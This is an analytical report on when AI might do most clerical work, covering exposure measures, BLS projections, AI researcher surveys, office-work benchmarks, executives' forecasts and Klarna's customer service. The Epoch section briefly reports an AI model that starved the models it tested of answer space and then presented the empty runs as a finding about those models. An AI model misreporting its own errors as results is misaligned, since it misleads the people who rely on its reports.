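### Theoretical and observed exposure

All these ratings are judgements about what AI could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) calculated what they call observed exposure from Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that a language model could speed up and it also appears in work-related use of Claude. It counts for more if people tend to hand the whole task over than if they use Claude as an assistant.

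Observed exposure was far lower than theoretical exposure. TechInformed reported that theoretical exposure was 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones, while observed exposure in the computer and mathematical group was 33%. Some single occupations had much higher observed exposure. According to The Decoder, it was highest for computer programmers, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%. About 30% of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards.

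Data entry keyers are near the top of both this list and the 2013 one, but programming ranks very differently on the two. Frey and Osborne's classifier gave programmers a roughly even chance of automation and rated developers among the safest workers, yet programming became one of the first tasks people gave to language models. The 2013 method worked better where learning systems had the weaknesses Frey and Osborne expected, which is a reason for caution about any current list of safe occupations.

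Observed exposure still does not measure how much of an occupation's work AI does. If Claude's records cover 67% of data entry tasks, that does not mean Claude enters 67% of the data. BLS notes that such measures match conversations to tasks without checking whether anyone in the occupation was using the AI at work. A shop owner who employs no data entry keyers could still add to that occupation's exposure by asking Claude to tidy a customer list. The records also exclude use of other companies' models and may over-represent early adopters.

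Angelo (2026) reported Anthropic's results in *Fortune* under the headline *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*. BLS combines Anthropic's measure with four others in its own exposure categories, but warns that these categories do not estimate how many workers AI will replace, how likely employers are to adopt it, or whether employment will fall.

### Official projections for clerks and programmers

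BLS publishes separate employment forecasts, which it calls projections because they depend on stated assumptions. In *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, BLS projects that office and administrative employment will fall by 4.0% between 2025 and 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5%. The loss of 752,100 office and administrative jobs is the largest for any major occupational group, but about 18 million would remain.

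The decline is much steeper in a few narrow occupations. BLS's *Fastest declining occupations* puts it at 34.4% for word processors and typists, 25.5% for data entry keyers and 15.9% for payroll clerks. For larger occupations, BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives smaller declines of 6.0% for general office clerks, 5.6% for bookkeeping clerks and 5.3% for customer service representatives. The number of medical secretaries grows by 4.8%.

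BLS projects that employment of programmers will fall 7.3% and that employment of software developers will rise 10.2%. According to BLS's *Computer Programmers*, companies will probably automate the repetitive part of programmers' work and give some of the harder part to developers. But BLS has become less optimistic about developers too. It earlier projected that their employment would grow 17.9% from 2023 to 2033 and 15.8% from 2024 to 2034.

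BLS projects growth in some highly exposed occupations and decline in others. It puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its highest exposure category, but projects a 5.3% fall for customer service representatives and a 3.8% rise for web developers. Massenkoff and McCrory found that occupations with higher observed exposure tended to have weaker projected growth. This is not independent confirmation, because BLS staff had used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study for earlier projections.

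The projections are also poor evidence against an early date. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* defends this by noting that employers often take time to work out how to use a new technology, and the record since 1958 supports that argument. But BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. Anyone who expects AI to do most clerical work by 2030 rejects the assumption of a historical pace, so the projected 4.0% cannot show that they are wrong.

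### From exposure to a date

Measures of exposure are better at showing the order in which occupations might change than when they will change. All the measures here put routine clerical work near the front of that order, which is a good reason to expect AI to be able to do it before, say, nursing. But they are consistent with AI becoming capable of clerical work in 2028 or in 2045.

A forecaster would need to know how fast exposure rises and how high it has to be to get a capability date. The theoretical ratings that BLS uses reflect AI as of mid-2023 at the latest, so they leave out what agents have become able to do since then. The ratings also treat tasks as independent, so they don't account for bottlenecks such as the disputed bills in the invoice office.

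Observed exposure is more useful for estimating when AI will be adopted, but only if researchers measure it repeatedly, because a single measurement doesn't show how fast it is rising. In computer and mathematical work, the gap between theoretical and observed exposure was 61 percentage points. That gap would close in about six years if observed exposure rose by 10 points a year, and in about two years if it rose by 30. Theoretical exposure can also rise as models improve, and companies may never find it worthwhile to use AI for some tasks it could speed up.

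## Surveys that ask AI researchers when tasks and jobs will be automated

Measures of exposure give an order for automation but no dates. One way to get dates is to ask AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led such surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (about 21%) answered. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded to six conferences and journals and offered $50 for a response. In that round, 2,778 people replied, 15% of those reached.

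Low response rates would distort the results if people who expect fast progress were more likely to reply, so the invitations said little about the topic. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author. This probably had little effect on the results, since the dates people gave did not differ significantly with citation count. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 round should be out soon.

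### From three guesses to one date

The surveys ask about capability dates. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for each question. Half of them receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then combine the answers:

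1. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This gives a smooth curve, Fᵢ(t), for the probability that person i puts on the event happening within t years.
2. They average the n curves, so that F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n.
3. They report the year in which F reaches 50%.

The averaged curve may not match any respondent's opinion. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%.

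### The dates, and how they moved

The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached 50%. For the 2016 round, it converts the published number of years into a date.

| Item | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking as good as a human operator's | 2024 | by 2033 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | by 2033 |
| Replicating a machine learning paper | not asked | 2035 |
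| Doing a machine learning study and writing the paper | not asked | 2042 |
| The job of AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on respondents' region | earlier than in 2016 |
| All tasks | 2061 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2138 | 2116 |

Telephone banking is the survey task closest to clerical work. It includes one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card, and requires that the machine annoy customers no more than people do. The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations also cover surgery and house wiring, so they only set an upper limit on the date for clerical work.

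Respondents tended to think their own field would be among the last to become automatable. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs.

The forecast date for automating all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. It then moved to 2047 in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for all occupations moved later, to 2164, by 2022 and then earlier, to 2116, in 2023. Forecasts for single tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) also compares forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and finds that 15 of the dates had moved later.

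A separate survey in 2019 suggests that researchers did not foresee the coming progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Three uneventful years could explain a small delay, but hardly one of 14 years. ChatGPT appeared about three years after the 2019 survey.

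### Why the wording matters so much

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks. This is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. Yet the gap was more than 60 years in all three rounds of the survey.

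Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for the automation of all jobs than for the automation of all tasks. They told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They first asked the people in the jobs group about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem more remote. Some people may also have estimated when automation would be adopted, although they were asked to consider only when it would be feasible.

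The same problem affects the forecast about AI research. In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task by 2061, but the earliest regional date for automating the job of AI researcher was 2096. AI research is a set of tasks, so a reader could use the survey to support either date for automating it, although the dates are 35 years apart.

Even asking people for years instead of probabilities had a large effect on their forecasts. In 2023, those asked for years gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities reached 50% only at 34 years. Grace and colleagues have no evidence about which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

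Researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for all tasks and far from the 93 forecast for all occupations. This is some reason to prefer the task wording, though the projection assumes a constant pace and most respondents thought progress had sped up.

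No single date from these surveys is very reliable, because a seemingly minor change in wording can move it by decades. Changes between rounds are more informative because the wording stays the same. The longer of the two 2023 answers was 34 years, still shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, so the shift towards earlier dates was larger than this particular effect of wording.

### Newer evidence on automating AI research

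The Grace surveys collect forecast dates but few of the reasons behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to longer conversations and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities.

Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI gets better at programming, then works more independently, and eventually does research. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising a good idea, since a model can easily produce many ideas. Computing power was the most commonly mentioned limit, raised in 11 interviews.

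Researchers at the companies mostly thought gradual improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers may know more, because they watch progress from the inside. But people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and some interviewees pointed out that the companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Field and colleagues did not sample at random or calculate a combined date, so the interviews help explain the disagreement about dates but do not settle it.

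METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) covers the pilot study in which specialists gave a 20% chance of a sharp acceleration and general forecasters gave 8%. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The specialists were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and the general forecasters were ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

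The question was about "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A sharp acceleration meant two years before 2029 in which effective compute grew at least three times as fast as it had from 2018 to 2024.

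When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, while the specialists' median hardly moved, to 20.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' median views could give AI at most a 44% chance (8/18) of reaching that level, because a higher chance would by itself push the probability of acceleration above 8%. Both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI reached that level. These figures are rough because there were only 18 participants.

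### How the forecasts have turned out

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 task forecasts after almost seven years. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to reach nine of the milestones by then, and it had reached ten. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, slightly better than always answering 50%. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. As of early 2023, there was no sign that researchers generally predicted milestones too late.

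One of the more distant forecasts now looks far too late. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model won a gold medal in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The comparison is inexact because the two contests differ and a gold medal does not require matching the best entrants.

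The programming forecasts were too late by a smaller margin. ChatGPT could write simple Python algorithms by the end of 2022, over a year earlier than the 2016 survey had forecast. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but by February 2026 AI agents were already writing web browsers and compilers, which are much larger programs.

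Researchers' forecasts for physical work, by contrast, were too early. In 2016 they expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues still gave this as an example of future progress in robotics. Researchers also forecast later dates for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons in 2022 and 2023 than they had in 2016. Of the four occupations, only AI researcher had its forecast date move earlier.

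Specialist forecasters have made similar errors about programming. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported the first repeat of a question from 2025, which allows readers to track how the panel revises its views.

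Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon was too low. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI completes about half the time. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR measured about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the best model at the time of her forecast. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra no longer found 24 hours plausible for December and raised her guess to over 100.

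She traced the error to a rule of thumb. She had assumed about two doublings a year, roughly the average since 2019, and then added a little. In 2025 alone the horizon had doubled every three and a half months, a pace that would have given her 54 hours. She had known about the faster recent growth but had given it too little weight.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years.

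Forecasters do not always guess too low. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, asked people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed the answers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

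### Whether to move the survey dates earlier

A single correction would not suit every date. The 2016 respondents expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants, and an AI model won Olympiad gold after nine. Shortening all their waiting times by the same factor would move the date for automating all occupations from 2138 to about 2048. But it would also bring forward the dates for robots, which researchers have already tended to set too early.

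The list of surprises is also biased towards forecasts that were too late. As of December 2026, AI may already have reached a milestone forecast for 2050, but it cannot yet have missed that date. Anyone who looks only at milestones that AI has reached will therefore find that the forecasts were too cautious. Levermore's method is fairer because it also counts the milestones that AI has missed, and its results did not support moving the dates earlier. However, he applied it before most of the large surprises in mathematics and programming.

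Correcting the dates by type of work is easier to defend. Researchers and specialist forecasters have repeatedly predicted dates that were too late for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The survey dates for writing code and replicating papers should therefore move earlier, probably by years. The case for an earlier date is weaker for choosing research ideas, which many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected to be harder for AI than running experiments.

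Clerical work doesn't need a robot, so the errors about laundry and trucks are no reason to expect its automation to take longer. Its routine parts are also easy to check, which suggests an earlier date for them. But telephone banking is the only item in the table that resembles a clerical job, and success at it depends partly on whether customers find the machine annoying. The surveys cover too little office work to justify adjusting the forecasts by any particular amount.

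## Tests of AI on paid office work

Researchers can give AI office work and have professionals judge the results, instead of asking people to predict when AI will be able to do it. Two such tests, both published in autumn 2025, had results that seemed to contradict each other. In OpenAI's GDPval, the best model did at least as well as an experienced professional in almost half of the comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent produced acceptable work on only one project in 40.

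### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector it includes about five occupations with the largest total pay, counting only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Many of the 44 occupations are professional or managerial, but a few are clerical, such as shipping and inventory clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some files, and the finished work of a human expert. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

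*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one of the more clerical tasks in GDPval, in which the model plays a service representative at a government agency. The model has to find the relevant rules on the web and draft an email answering a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for US federal employees. A professional in the same occupation then reads the request and ranks two unlabelled emails, one by the model and one by a human expert. A real clerk would probably also confirm who is asking, open that person's account and record the reply. GDPval leaves these steps out because it excludes work that needs personal data, an employer's own software or contact with other people.

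Graders spent an average of over an hour on each comparison. In the first results, covering 220 of the tasks, they rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

The 74% comes from comparing the model's work with a human's, so it doesn't measure how often the work was good enough to use. A model's email can be better than the human's and still contain a mistake that no employer would accept, or be worse and still be perfectly usable. The judgements are also noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

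Later results compare models with each other but not with people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs its own version and reports Elo ratings calculated from head-to-head comparisons between models. It rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means a judge would prefer the newer model's work about 44% of the time. Progress on these tasks has therefore not been steady from model to model, though the best models of late 2026 would probably beat the 74% from February.

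### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected past projects, mainly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240. Most had been done for paying clients. Each includes the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

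In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent receives a project's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Three human evaluators then compare its work with a professional's. The project counts as automated only if a majority of them judge that the agent fulfilled the brief at least as well as the professional and that a reasonable client would accept the result.

The best agent at the launch, a product called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

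Part of the increase came from more generous test conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project, and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. But the models also improved. Brand and Burnham note that the longer time limit and extra software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%.

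The remaining failures are often obvious to a professional. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture but made it with an image generator. The three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to be rendered from was crude and malformed.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The amount of context cannot explain much of this gap, because both tests give the agent nearly all the information it needs or require it to search the web.

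The average Remote Labor Index project takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The pattern is uncertain because there were so few successes, but it does not support the idea that length is the main obstacle.

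The difference in the kind of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the finished work is usually text, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of animation, product design and architecture, so an agent has to operate specialised programs and notice when something looks wrong. Agents' early successes on the index included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to the work in GDPval.

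The two tests also set different standards for acceptable work. In GDPval, the model's work passes if a grader prefers it or calls it a tie, while the Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept it. Nobody has graded the same work by both standards, so it is unknown how much this difference affects the results.

GDPval's tasks are more relevant to clerical work than those in the Remote Labor Index, but the index applies a more relevant standard. An agent that cannot animate an advertisement might still process invoices very well, so the 15.8% result on the index is weak evidence against AI taking over clerical work early. The index also excludes customer service, one of the largest clerical occupations, because it requires contact with clients.

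### Tests closer to the conditions of an office

Office workers rarely receive a complete description of a task with exactly the right files attached. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when requests gave less context. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, reproduces part of this difficulty by hiding the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours. Another AI checks each answer against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though on a revised version of the test.

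The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then reported the empty runs as a finding about those models. Epoch dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. In a later round, none of six models met the employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

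Epoch's tasks require more judgement than most clerical ones. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is closer to routine office work because it tests business workflows. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on Artificial Analysis's version in September. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a score of 41.4% for the same model on AutomationBench. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%. Because GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by almost 28 points, neither is a reliable estimate of the share of office workflows that AI can handle.

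Agents also need to use desktop programs, many of which other software can't easily control directly. The agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another screenshot to see the result. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Even if the score includes no partial credit, an agent at this level would fail more than one task in four.

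### How small errors accumulate

Most clerical jobs consist of many small steps, so even a low error rate per step can spoil the whole job. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
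|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes are not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult cases, more of the other runs will be free of mistakes than the formula predicts.

Bookkeeping is a hard case because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so mistakes carry forward. Mercor tests AI on accounting tasks that involve accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, and Artificial Analysis tests models on multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Keeping one set of books for a year would be a stricter test. An agent that recorded 500 transactions a month with 99% accuracy would make about 60 mistakes in a year. If each mistake were worth $100, the net error would be $6,000 if they all fell in the same direction, but typically about $775 ($100 × √60) if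 the directions were random, because the mistakes would mostly cancel.

An agent that looks up earlier entries for guidance can easily make the second kind of error. If it records a $400 software subscription as office furniture in January and then copies that entry every month, $4,800 is in the wrong account by December.

Checking the work can greatly improve these results. If a check after each step finds and corrects a share c of the mistakes, an error rate of e falls to e(1 − c). With an error rate of 1% and a check that catches nine mistakes in ten, the reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to 90%. Offices also use checks to get reliable accounts from clerks who make mistakes. Comparing the books with the bank statement each month will reveal a missing payment or a wrong amount. Somebody also has to review the accounts to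 find errors like the misfiled subscription, which the comparison will miss because the payment itself was correct.

AI can do some of the checking. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its work carefully, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, which left about three quarters of the faulty files uncorrected. An AI checker may also miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it approved.

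If people check the AI's work, the time saved depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a worker needs H hours to do a task and R hours to review the AI's attempt, and redoes the task whenever the attempt is bad. If attempts are good with probability p, the expected time is R + (1 − p)H, which is less than H only if p is greater than R/H. For a seven-hour GDPval task and a one-hour review, AI saves time if it succeeds more than one time in seven. For an invoice that takes a minute to process and half a minute to check, AI has to succeed more than half the time. Short clerical tasks therefore need much more reliable AI than long professional ones for it to save time.

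### What score would be enough

An average score of 70% could come from an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, or from one that fails each task 30% of the time. Without checking the work, an employer could hand over 70 tasks to the first agent but none to the second. Repeating each task helps distinguish the two. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could have been anything from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once.

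A convincing test of clerical work would draw its tasks in proportion to the hours clerks spend on them, and would include disputed invoices. Agents would work in an office's own software for several months, and their mistakes would stay in the records. AI would count as able to do most clerical tasks if its work needed no more correction than a competent clerk's on tasks that fill more than half of those hours. Researchers would have to measure clerks under the same conditions to set that standard, but for routine work, 99% of items correct is a reasonable stand-in.

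By that standard, the best systems of late 2026 can probably do some individual clerical tasks, especially those with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. The tests do not show that they can do most clerical work without routine human checking. On business workflows and desktop software, the systems still lose between about 30% and 60% of the marks, which is far from a failure rate of 1%.

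Failure rates are falling, but much faster on some tests than on others. On APEX-Agents, the best system's failure rate fell from 70% in February 2026 to 24.5% later in the year, by a factor of almost three. If that took nine months, the same rate of improvement would bring it to about 1% in early 2029. However, the test was revised, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was, and the last few failures are often the hardest to remove. On Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, the failure rate fell only from 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 31% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI would need 13 or 14 more reductions of the same proportion to reach 1%.

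Agents are also unlikely to reach the standard on every clerical task at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. The date when AI can do most clerical tasks would then fall partway through a long transition.

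## Forecasts by AI executives for office jobs, and the employment record

In the tests of late 2026, AI could not yet do most clerical work without a person routinely checking it. Two prominent executives had nevertheless forecast early dates by which AI would transform white-collar work, which includes clerical jobs, law, accounting and management. Company announcements, payroll records and layoff counts show how much of this change had happened by the end of 2026.

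### Two forecasts with dates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast therefore covers May 2026 to May 2030.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline in February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as telling the *Financial Times* that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

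Suleyman and Amodei both lead businesses that gain customers if employers believe their forecasts. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TechSpot, Suleyman said in the same interview that Microsoft expected to win a large share of the business market with "professional-grade AGI", its term for AI that can do almost everything a human professional does. Amodei spoke to Axios after a day on stage promoting his company's technology. His incentives are more mixed, because a warning of mass unemployment invites regulation and because he suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3% of the revenue from their models.

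Amodei's forecast is hard to check because no official series counts entry-level white-collar jobs. A reasonable substitute is the number of people in their early twenties who work in office occupations. The forecast would come true if that number fell to half its May 2025 level by May 2030, unemployment reached 10%, and the main cause was AI rather than an ordinary recession. Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, so strictly speaking no outcome would prove him wrong.

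Suleyman's forecast mixes a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about what offices will use it for. For the first to come true, AI would have to be able to do more than half of professional computer work by August 2027, with no more correction than a competent professional's work needs. For the second, offices would have to be using AI to do that work by then. Drafts that a person has to check would not count as "fully automated".

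Four months later Suleyman objected to how people had understood him. CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar* reports that he told a podcast he had said "tasks". Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* treated this as a retreat, but the original quotation does say "tasks". The clarification does not change the deadline. It is also less reassuring about jobs than it may seem, because an employer who automates most tasks can divide the rest among fewer people.

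Amodei has changed his emphasis more than once. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that in May 2026 he moved away from his earlier warnings and appealed to the Jevons paradox, a name for the kind of growth in demand that kept clerical employment rising until 1980. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment would then hold steady only if customers wanted about ten times as much of the work, and demand for invoices, for example, is unlikely to grow that much. In June he again warned of large and lasting job losses, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

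### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was one of the first large firms to say how much office work AI had taken over. Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and equated this with the work of 700 full-time employees. It said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and got their problems solved in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add about $40 million to profits that year.

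In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and that its AI assistant had given generic answers and failed on complicated questions.

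Klarna reversed its plan to rely almost entirely on AI, but it did not take work away from the assistant. By November 2025, the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Big Technology reports that the assistant had also learned to handle harder requests, such as explaining to customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service.

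Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. But active users rose by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. That is a useful saving, though much smaller than one might expect from the share of chats.

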